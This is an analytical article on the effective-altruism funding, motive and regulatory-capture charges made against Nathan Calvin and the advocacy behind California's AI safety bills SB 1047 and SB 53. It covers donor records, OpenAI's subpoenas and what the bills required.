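# Nathan Calvin's replies to the charge that AI safety advocacy is an effective-altruist operation

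## Who Nathan Calvin is and what the critics say

Nathan Calvin is a lawyer in Washington, D.C., who worked on two California bills about the safety of advanced AI. He earned a law degree and a master's in public policy at Stanford, then spent a year as a technology policy fellow with the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He next became senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, described as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. There he "spearheaded collaboration" with State Senator Scott Wiener on the first bill, SB 1047, according to *Nathan Calvin*, his staff biography at Encode. He then joined Encode, an advocacy group formerly called Encode Justice, which Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours she founded at 15. He worked on the second bill, SB 53, as Encode's general counsel and vice president of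 state affairs. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called him "a central figure" behind that bill when it announced a talk of his in April 2026. By August 2026 Encode listed him only as General Counsel.

Several investors and a senior White House adviser think that a philanthropic movement called effective altruism pays for the advocacy behind bills like these, that the advocates want to stop AI, and that the big AI companies end up with less competition. Most of these critics have never mentioned Calvin by name, but he helped shape one of the bills they complain about most.

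### The two bills

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that helps to draft and promote it. Senator Scott Wiener was the author of both bills, and his office named three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action promoted the bill in rather different terms from the AI safety groups. Its director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its unchecked power.

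SB 1047 applied to AI models above a certain size and cost. The final text, as described in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a "critical harm", publish a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. A critical harm meant mass casualties or an incident doing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers, and employees who reported violations would have had legal protection. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it measured support after amendments. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones "may emerge as equally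 or even more dangerous", and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He called the bill well-intentioned and did not criticize its backers.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection. To meet objections, lawmakers dropped a requirement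 for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and, again, Economic Security California Action. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a balance between safety and a thriving industry. It took effect at the start of 2026.

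Calvin has described both SB 1047 and SB 53 as putting into law voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made. He said this about SB 1047 in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. When Encode announced its co-sponsorship of SB 53 in July 2025, he said that the bill "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies".

### The terms of the accusation

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces it to two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Part of the movement prioritises preventing catastrophes that could threaten humanity's long-run future, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control. The name is also associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who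 was one of the movement's biggest benefactors until FTX collapsed in 2022 and was later convicted of fraud. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that interviewed Calvin, grew out of the movement.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker and a large funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Fortune (2024) reported during the fight over SB 1047 that the Center for AI Safety was among its grantees.

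Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by or for the companies they regulate. In this dispute it refers more narrowly to safety rules that shut out smaller rivals. Rules can have this effect because much of the cost of complying with them is fixed. If compliance costs $2 million a year in lawyers and paperwork, that is 0.4% of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 40% for a startup with $5 million. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors relatively more. Critics use the phrase both for rules that a company deliberately engineered and for rules that merely turn out this way, but evidence that a rule shuts out smaller rivals doesn't by itself show that a company engineered it to do so.

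### What the critics have said, in order

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a very large venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Calvin thought it was "maybe the loudest opponent" of SB 1047. On 19 June 2024 Anjney Midha, one of its general partners, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". Whether the bill covered a model depended partly on what the model cost to train, and *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) argued that nobody had settled whether that cost included data, researchers' salaries or earlier training runs that failed. Midha expected large technology companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to bend these definitions their way while startups and academics had no say. He also dismissed the risks as largely science fiction. He did not mention effective altruism, the bill's sponsors or Calvin.

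The funding of the bill's supporters came up the following month. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, responded to a list of EA-affiliated organisations supporting SB 1047 with "EA just doing EA things".

Dean Ball developed that jibe into a full argument later in the summer in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published in the online publication Pirate Wires. He was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and had no post at a16z. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which he called "EA's money arm". He also pointed to an older connection through housing. Wiener had long championed bills to get more homes built, and Open Philanthropy had given around $5 million to that cause, including $500,000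 to a group that sponsored one of his housing bills.

Ball argued that many effective altruists regard openly released AI models as a threat to all life and would rather see AI centralised under one laboratory or the government. As evidence, he cited the Center for AI Safety's proposal earlier that year for strict rules on models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^26 used in SB 1047. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's size.) He also noted that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill, though Hendrycks had since announced that he would divest. Here Ball was alleging personal gain, which is a different charge from saying that the bill helped big AI companies.

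Ball names Calvin and quotes him explaining that the Action Fund was created because policymakers, including Wiener, wanted a vehicle for more direct policy work. Calvin gave his own account to 80,000 Hours on 19 August 2024, though not in reply to Ball. He said that Wiener became interested through conversations in San Francisco, published a statement of intent, and then looked for organisations to help turn it into a full bill. In both accounts Wiener went to the advocates, but they differ on who was in charge after that. Calvin said the sponsors added technical detail to Wiener's intentions and that the senator was "very deeply in the details". Ball thought the advocates had in effect written the bill.

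Ball's later career suggests that the two camps are not fixed. The Federalist Society's speaker profile *Dean W. Ball* (2025) records that he advised the White House on AI policy and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation. In 2025 he supported SB 53, having been impressed by what newer AI models could do.

On 4 September 2025, while SB 53 was in its last weeks before the legislature, Collin McCune, also of a16z, published *The Precautionary Empire*, a general attack on technology regulation. McCune (2025) wrote that "well-funded advocacy networks" were shaping the rules, with money from large philanthropies and from established corporations that gain when competition is weak. He called this a case of "baptists and bootleggers", a phrase that comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because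 the laws helped their business. In his account, the idealists sincerely believe they are protecting the public, while the opportunists know they are protecting their market share. The essay criticises SB 1047 by name but identifies no advocacy group or donor, and it doesn't mention effective altruism or SB 53.

On 14 October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid"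 of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks did not mention Encode or Calvin, although people sometimes read the post as an attack on one or the other.

In November 2025 Sacks attacked the donors, writing of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and estimated that a few rich donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Her list included Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She said Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. Sacks argued that this "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, and cited polling in which 83% of respondents in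 China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is consistent with his theory, but it could have many other explanations because the two countries differ in many other ways. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks as well as its benefits.

By August 2026 Sacks had left his White House post. On the podcast he co-hosts, he repeated that the strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, explains that Sacks means Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, eliminating startups and openly released models as competitors. Amodei answered that his company tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage.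 A month later Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel".

### Three claims

People tend to run all of this together as a single accusation, but I would not be the first reader to find three claims in it:

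1. The funding claim: the money for the advocacy comes from effective altruists.
2. The motive claim: the advocates' real aim is to stop AI.
3. The capture claim: the rules they promote help incumbents, the large established companies that can bear compliance costs more easily than a new entrant.

Almost none of the critics makes all three claims at once. Midha makes only the capture claim. Ball makes the funding and motive claims, but his essay also lists Big Tech among the bill's critics, which is hard to reconcile with Midha's view that the bill was a gift to Big Tech. McCune makes the capture claim and points to philanthropic money, but he grants that the idealists are sincere. Sacks comes closest to making all three claims, though he made them in separate posts about different targets.

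The motive and capture claims are also in tension. A donor who really wants AI development to halt wants Anthropic to stop training models, and would see a law that leaves it with fewer rivals and more money for training as a failure. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Kahn, and it cannot keep doing so if AI development stops. McCune's baptists and bootleggers argument could reconcile the two claims, because two groups can back one bill for opposite reasons. A rule could even please both a little if it slowed the whole field and slowed newcomers most. But a critic would have to show that a particular rule does this, and say which group Calvin belongs to.

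Regulatory capture can also happen without effective altruists. McCune's main historical example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which he blames for the closure of more than a thousand community banks. Whether or not he is right, his explanation depends only on the cost of compliance and involves no philanthropists.

If the critics fully proved the funding claim, that would be some evidence about motive, since funders tend to pick grantees who share their outlook. It would not be very strong evidence, because effective altruists disagree about what to do. Roytburg notes that some groups close to the movement call for pauses in AI development, while Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that a pause would stop. Proving the funding claim would settle nothing about capture, because what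 SB 53 costs a startup depends on which companies it covers and what it requires of them, not on who paid the sponsors' salaries.

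## Who pays for the advocacy

The claim about funding is the easiest to check, because several of the foundations involved publish their grants. Ball was right that Open Philanthropy paid for much of the Center for AI Safety's work. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy ever funded Encode, though Encode does take money from other wealthy donors who worry about AI catastrophes. Calvin has publicly denied taking money from Elon Musk but has otherwise said little about funding.

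### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

Ball's figure of nearly $10 million is, if anything, too low. In Open Philanthropy's public grants database, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 awarded in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records a second general support grant, of $4,025,729, in April 2023. (Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, which pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.) These two grants total about $9.2 million, which is probably the source of Ball's figure. Open Philanthropy also lists $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship and for prizes at a machine learning conference, and $1,866,559 awarded in October 2023, bringing the total to $12,485,288. Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* show $13.0 million in grants to the center for 2023 and 2024,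 of which $9.2 million came from Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the award as an "exit grant", meant to cover about one year of operations. The center's largest donor had therefore already decided to stop funding it when Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, which makes it harder to argue that a donor was buying a bill. But a year from October 2023 runs to just after Newsom's veto, so Open Philanthropy's money was probably still helping to keep the center open throughout the campaign.

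All four grants went to the center, which is a charity. The Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047 and employed Calvin, is legally separate, although Dan Hendrycks led both. US tax law limits how much charities can lobby, while a "501(c)(4)" group like the Action Fund can lobby freely. In 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode that also featured Ball, Calvin said the Action Fund was created "partially" because of inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Pirate Wires kept the word "partially" in an earlier article, but Ball left it out when he quoted the remark. Calvin was explaining who asked for the help, which doesn't answer the critics' question about who paid for it.

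Much less is public about who funds the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund dates from July 2023, according to the tax filing reproduced in Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*. Its revenue that year was $718,870, all from contributions, according to Cause IQ. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, its revenue was about five times as much, at $3,577,153, according to Siviq. It doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that 501(c)(4) groups on both sides of the AI debate keep their donors private.

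One donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is known anyway because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, published the grant. The fund asks panels of outsiders to recommend where the money should go. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,621,000 for the Action Fund, including $1,120,000 awarded before the panels had finished. If all of it arrived in 2024, Tallinn supplied about 45% of the Action Fund's revenue in the year it fought for SB 1047. Ball's essay concentrated on Open Philanthropy and did not mention Tallinn.

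### Encode's donors

Encode's *Donate* page lists seven institutional funders: America's Promise Alliance, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the We Are Family Foundation. Encode says it has a "strict policy" against money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts gifts from other employees of those AI companies, and says it has received some from employees at every one. The distinction between executives and other employees is a little arbitrary, since an engineer with valuable shares in Anthropic could give without breaking the rule.

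Open Philanthropy is not among the seven, and no grant from it to Encode is publicly known. This doesn't quite prove that Open Philanthropy hasn't funded Encode, because Encode also has individual donors it doesn't name.

Encode gives no sums either, but some of its funders do. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a grant of $250,000 for general support, which the institute's *2024 Grants* places among that year's awards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms the reported figure of $516,000 from Tallinn, of which $234,000 was an early award. The fund warns that some recommendations never become grants. These are its recommendations for the organisations behind the two bills:

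| Organisation | Bill sponsored | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | None directly | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SB 1047 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | Both | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | SB 53 | Not listed | $383,000 |
| Economic Security California Action | Both | Not listed | Not listed |

Two of these groups received more than the 2025 figures show. The fund had already awarded $433,911 to the Center for AI Safety and $520,000 to the Secure AI Project, more than the panels later recommended.

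Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute together account for up to $816,000 of Encode's funding over the two years. Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, so this was probably a large part of its budget, but outsiders can't tell how large without knowing its total income. By August 2026 Encode listed ten people on its team, and the published list doesn't show who is paying for the other seven.

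The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no formal tie to effective altruism, and some of Encode's other funders, such as Archewell, the foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan, have little to do with the movement. But the fund's 2025 round included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and critics have long placed Tallinn in the same circles. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* names him alongside Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried as a backer of the AI safety movement. Encode gets substantial support from donors who give because they think AI could be catastrophic. That is most of what the critics mean, so it would be rather legalistic to reply that they had named the wrong foundation.

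Some of the people who help to decide where this money goes also publish Calvin's side of the story, or have ties to outlets that do. Tallinn's advisers in 2024 included Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. The 2025 panels included Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution. Calvin gave his two long interviews on SB 1047 to those outlets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sat on the three-person panel that recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 in 2025, and later that year he wrote at length in Encode's defence. Nothing suggests that anyone traded coverage for grants.

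### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pressed Calvin harder about money than any critic of effective altruism did. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that the company served two subpoenas in early August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

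The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's long legal fight with Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a rival, xAI. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI suspected that competitors were paying its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* repeats a complaint from the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Calvin answered at the time that OpenAI had trouble believing in an organisation of people who "just, like, actually care about this".

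Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribes them. Six concerned Musk, Meta or a bid to buy OpenAI. The other three went further:

- Request 5 asked for documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, with the name of each donor and the amount and date of each gift.
- Request 6 asked for everything Encode and Calvin had on OpenAI's governance and any change to it.
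- Request 7 asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53", including, but not only, anything that involved Musk.

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill before telling the story on X on 10 October 2025. Goldman (2025) covered the thread the same day in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin wrote that Musk had no part in Encode or SB 53, "doesn't fund us" and had never spoken to the group. He partly conceded that OpenAI could ask Encode about its funders, writing that if it had stopped there, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". He objected to the demand for his own texts and emails with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, which OpenAI made while lawmakers were still debating the bill. He had refused to hand them over, and said OpenAI never replied to his objection.

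Kwon replied within hours that Encode was among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and that its funding "has not been fully disclosed", which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He called a subpoena "a routine step in litigation". When people pointed to the request about SB 53, he added that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate something narrower. That may well be usual, but if Calvin is right that OpenAI never answered his objection, no such negotiation took place here. Kwon also wrote that discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit collect evidence, had closed, and "that's that", so OpenAI seems to have ended the episode without the documents it wanted.

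Kwon had a point about disclosure, because a list of names without amounts doesn't show whether a donor gave $5,000 or paid most of the salaries. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had declined to produce documents because Musk does not fund it. That is a reason to refuse the requests about Musk, but request 5 covered every donor. Mowshowitz had a better reason to refuse that one. In what he calls an amateur legal analysis, he thought it violated the constitutional protection for private association. The Supreme Court relied on that protection in 2021 when it struck down California's rule that charities must report their major donors to the state. But even if a group has the right to keep its donors' gifts private, the public may still not know how large those gifts are. Calvin did not address Kwon's point himself. According to Mowshowitz, he responded to Kwon by quoting other people's criticisms.

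Kwon could have learned some of this without a subpoena, because the Future of Life Institute had posted its $250,000 grant to Encode in February 2025, six months before the subpoena. OpenAI plainly had the institute in mind, since two of the requests named it alongside Musk and Meta. Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and Reuters reported in March 2023, citing the European Union's register of lobbyists, that the Musk Foundation was among the institute's main funders. Some of Musk's money may therefore have reached Encode through the institute. No one has produced evidence that Musk had any say in the grant, and Calvin's claim that Musk "doesn't fund us" is true in the ordinary sense of the words.

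Calvin's former employer had a more visible connection to Musk through Hendrycks, whom Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes as a safety adviser at Musk's company xAI. But advising a company is different from taking its owner's donations, and OpenAI was asking about Encode, not Calvin's former employer.

O'Leary was right to ask the narrower question of whether the groups' backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor when it announced its first large investment round in May 2021. If Tallinn still held that stake in 2025, one of Encode's biggest known donors had money in a rival of OpenAI, though not the rival OpenAI was suing. Encode's policy bars executives of AI companies from donating but does not mention investors.

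None of this answers the claim about effective altruism. Calvin was replying to OpenAI, which had asked about Musk, and Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" came a month after the thread. Calvin does not appear to have publicly addressed Open Philanthropy's grants or other effective-altruist money, either in reply to Ball, who named him, or to anyone else. He could have pointed out that Open Philanthropy was already ending its support for the Center for AI Safety before SB 1047 existed, or that it isn't among Encode's listed funders.

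### What a donor's name can show

If the critics are right about all of the funding, the best argument that it matters is one Ball makes in passing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Ball writes, lawmakers felt they had to do something about AI, and they turned to groups funded by effective altruists because "they were the only ones who showed up". On this view, the donors paid for a few dozen people to be available, and that was enough to get their favourite problem a bill before other people's problems, without bribing or instructing anybody. Calvin's own account of the Action Fund fits this quite well. He said on the podcast that he also cared about deepfakes, the future of work and racial bias in government systems, but SB 1047 was about catastrophes.

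That is a fair complaint about whose worries get attention in Sacramento, but it doesn't show whether the resulting bill is good. A reader can judge, without knowing who paid Calvin's salary, whether SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is too long, too short or pointless. Legislators also judged the bill when they dropped its audits.

Donors matter more when the public has to take an advocate's word for something. If Encode says that a catastrophe is likely, or that a rule will cost companies very little, it helps to know that its funders already believed the first claim and would probably like people to believe the second. The same caution applies to a16z when its partners predict that a bill will ruin the kind of company they invest in.

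The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended grants for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball later joined. It recommended $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, more than it recommended for Encode in either year. Anyone who rejects Calvin's arguments because Tallinn helps pay for them would have to reject the work of Ball's colleagues on the same grounds.

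## Whether the aim is to stop AI

Calvin's critics rarely set out the claim about motives in full, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. The people behind these bills believe that AI may end humanity.
2. People who believe that want AI development to stop.
3. No legislature will vote for a halt, so they ask for a modest bill and plan to build on it.

Ball came close to saying this when he wrote that "doomers" led nearly all the early AI policy groups, though he mostly accused them of wanting to run AI development themselves. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* treats proposed bills as proof of "the extreme measures E.A.'s AI doomsayers support". The Decoder reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by tech investors and AI firms, warned in 2025 of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

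Critics are right that Calvin's former employer, the Center for AI Safety, believes AI could cause human extinction. The center is best known for a public statement saying so. But not everyone who believes this wants to stop AI. Calvin pointed out in 2024 that the leaders of email companies never signed open letters warning that email might kill everyone. Leaders of AI companies did sign such letters about AI, and they kept building it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes chief executives of leading AI companies calling for a slowdown in September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. People who share the belief have built AI, asked to slow it down and asked to stop it, so a critic needs further evidence to say which of these Calvin wants.

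### What Calvin says he wants

Calvin debated Ball twice on The Cognitive Revolution, in May and August 2024, and nobody mentioned effective altruism by name either time. He opened the first debate by describing his outlook as "just very uncertain". He used GPT-4 every day, disliked unnecessary regulation, and admired campaigns to build more housing and reform the Food and Drug Administration. He worried about a powerful model escaping human control, but increasingly also about people using AI to carry out biological attacks or attack critical infrastructure.

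Ball complained that AI safety advocates aren't entitled to get their way "because you were here first". Calvin agreed completely. He said that people on LessWrong, an online forum popular with effective altruists, don't get to decide what happens just because they thought about AI 15 years ago, and neither does Mark Zuckerberg just because he buys a lot of chips. This is probably the closest Calvin has come to distancing himself from the movement. He said it months before Ball's essay on the bill's backers, so he wasn't responding to that essay.

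One remark from the same debate supports the critics. In his closing statement Calvin said that in a perfect world he would like to "have a really long deliberative period so we can get this exactly right". The machine-made transcript is garbled just before this, but he seems to have meant holding AI where it was for a few years. He immediately added that we do not live in that world. Earlier he had said he would love to spend five years working out safety standards before writing them into law, so he may have been thinking mainly about the rules. Still, a critic could fairly say that Calvin would have welcomed a pause if offered one, though the remark does not show that he was working to get one.

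Calvin said in 2025 that OpenAI struggled to believe Encode's staff "actually care about this." His remark does little to show whether the aim is to stop AI, because someone who sincerely wanted to stop it would care too.

Nobody can check whether such statements are sincere. An advocate would have good reason to tell legislators how much he enjoys GPT-4 whether he really enjoys it or secretly wants to halt AI. A critic can also explain away any moderate proposal as a tactic, but then no proposal could count against the theory that advocates want to stop AI.

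### Who else backed SB 1047

Calvin told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the bill had "a really wide variety of supporters". He named the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, SEIU (one of the largest unions in the United States), the Latino Community Foundation, and two AI startups, Notion and Imbue. Encode also names Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times.

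Ball thought this support was thin. He wrote in his essay that "almost all other relevant parties outside the Effective Altruism community" had opposed the bill for months. He listed hundreds of academic researchers, venture capitalists, most startup founders, Big Tech and several prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. He described the bill's supporters as a handful of academics and an even smaller handful of startups, "often EA-aligned", though he didn't say which ones.

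Ball has a good case if the relevant parties are the people who build AI or invest in it. But SEIU, a union of service workers, is also relevant if AI is going to change its members' jobs, and it is not an effective-altruist group by any normal standard. Buterin is a weaker example for Calvin, since he is one of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list.

Even a broad coalition is fairly weak evidence of what the drafters wanted, because a union can support a bill for its own reasons. Support from the startups Notion and Imbue is better evidence. Both build AI products, and a halt to AI development would hurt them, so they presumably read the bill and concluded that it wouldn't cause one.

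Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, reported a more ordinary motive among some of SB 1047's backers, who feared a second Trump presidency would undo federal AI policy. Calvin similarly argued to 80,000 Hours that it was better to put the rules in a statute because a new administration or a court could undo President Biden's executive order on AI.

### Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

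On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires suggested that Hendrycks had a financial motive for supporting SB 1047. He had testified for the bill that month, and Gray Swan, the startup he had co-founded, had just launched with tools for making AI systems safer. Hendrycks replied that the bill's outside audits would only check whether a company had done what it said it did, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would need test data, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply.

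Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and said it would never be a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks later took an advisory job at the data company Scale AI for $12 a year.

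Calvin does not appear to have commented publicly on the stake. He contacted Pirate Wires about the article, but only to clarify when the Action Fund was created.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest for a time, and he should probably have sold his stake before he testified. But the conflict is poor evidence that he wanted to stop AI, because a company that sells safety tools to AI developers depends on those developers staying in business.

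### Whether donors manufactured the public's distrust

Sacks extended the claim about motives beyond any particular bill, arguing that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. His main evidence was the gap between Chinese and American attitudes toward AI in polls.

A poll like this shows what people think at one moment, but not what made them think it. To show that donors were responsible, Sacks would need more evidence, such as a survey that followed people over time and found that those who came across the donors' messages grew more worried than similar people who didn't.

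Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than the dangers "the billionaires talk about". If he is right, the $1 billion that donors spent warning about extinction had little effect on what most people fear. But Adelstein is sympathetic to the movement, and he offered no figures. Even then, a campaign about one danger might make people more suspicious of AI in general.

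In August 2024 Calvin thought the public was worried about AI but that it was "not an incredibly salient issue". That had changed by September 2026, when public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. What set off the surge was a resignation from an AI company and then the statements of chief executives, which is awkward for the theory that philanthropists are behind it all. (Hendrycks is hardly a neutral witness on this.)

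Supporters of regulation can misuse polls too. Calvin's interviewer at 80,000 Hours recalled that about three-quarters of Californians supported SB 1047. People who have never heard of a bill can only react to the pollster's description of it. Calvin acknowledged in his second debate with Ball that people disputed some of the polling.

### What SB 1047 would have required

A bill's text is better evidence than anyone's account of their motives, because courts and companies have to follow the text, not what a lobbyist privately hoped for. Ball made much the same point in May 2024, when he said legislation "should be judged by its effect and not by its motivations", though his own essay that summer was largely about motives.

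Calvin told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047 was "remarkably modest and deferential to companies". Many people in AI safety wanted something stronger, he said, and he gave three examples:

- Licensing, under which a developer needs the government's permission to train a model.
- Strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its model causes, however careful it was.
- Safety testing carried out by the government itself.

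The bill contained none of them. It would have required developers to take reasonable care, which Calvin thought existing law already required. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the second debate with Ball, he also contrasted the bill with an international pause. He said a pause would have "tremendous costs" and would make sense only to someone with very specific beliefs about AI. He compared the situation to finding a new virus that might fizzle out or become a pandemic. Shutting down society at that point would be a mistake, but starting work on a vaccine would be sensible.

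He was less consistent about how modest the bill was. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "a quite significant step forward", similar in size to the European Union's AI Act, a very large piece of regulation. When the interviewer asked whether more efficient training methods might soon make the bill outdated, he took this as a reason to want a stronger bill but doubted that one could pass. So the bill was modest at least partly because of what the legislature would accept.

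Calvin was willing to stop one thing, the open release of some models. The bill could have kept a developer from releasing a very expensive model for anyone to download and modify if testing showed that it could cause a catastrophe and the developer had no way to prevent misuse. Calvin considered this "a pretty narrow circumstance". Ball had called an earlier version of the bill "a legislated gradual death of open source AI" because he expected it to cover more and more models. Even if Ball was right, companies could have gone on training new models and selling access to them.

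Calvin argues that liability works for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. A company that tests its model, finds nothing alarming and releases it owes nothing if no harm follows. But a halt to AI development costs a great deal even if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, objected that it was "kind of dismissive" to suggest that the bill cost nothing if the risks weren't real, since it would cost companies money and might change their incentives. Calvin replied that testing is cheap compared with training a huge model and that leading companies already did it. He compared the expense to insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn down.

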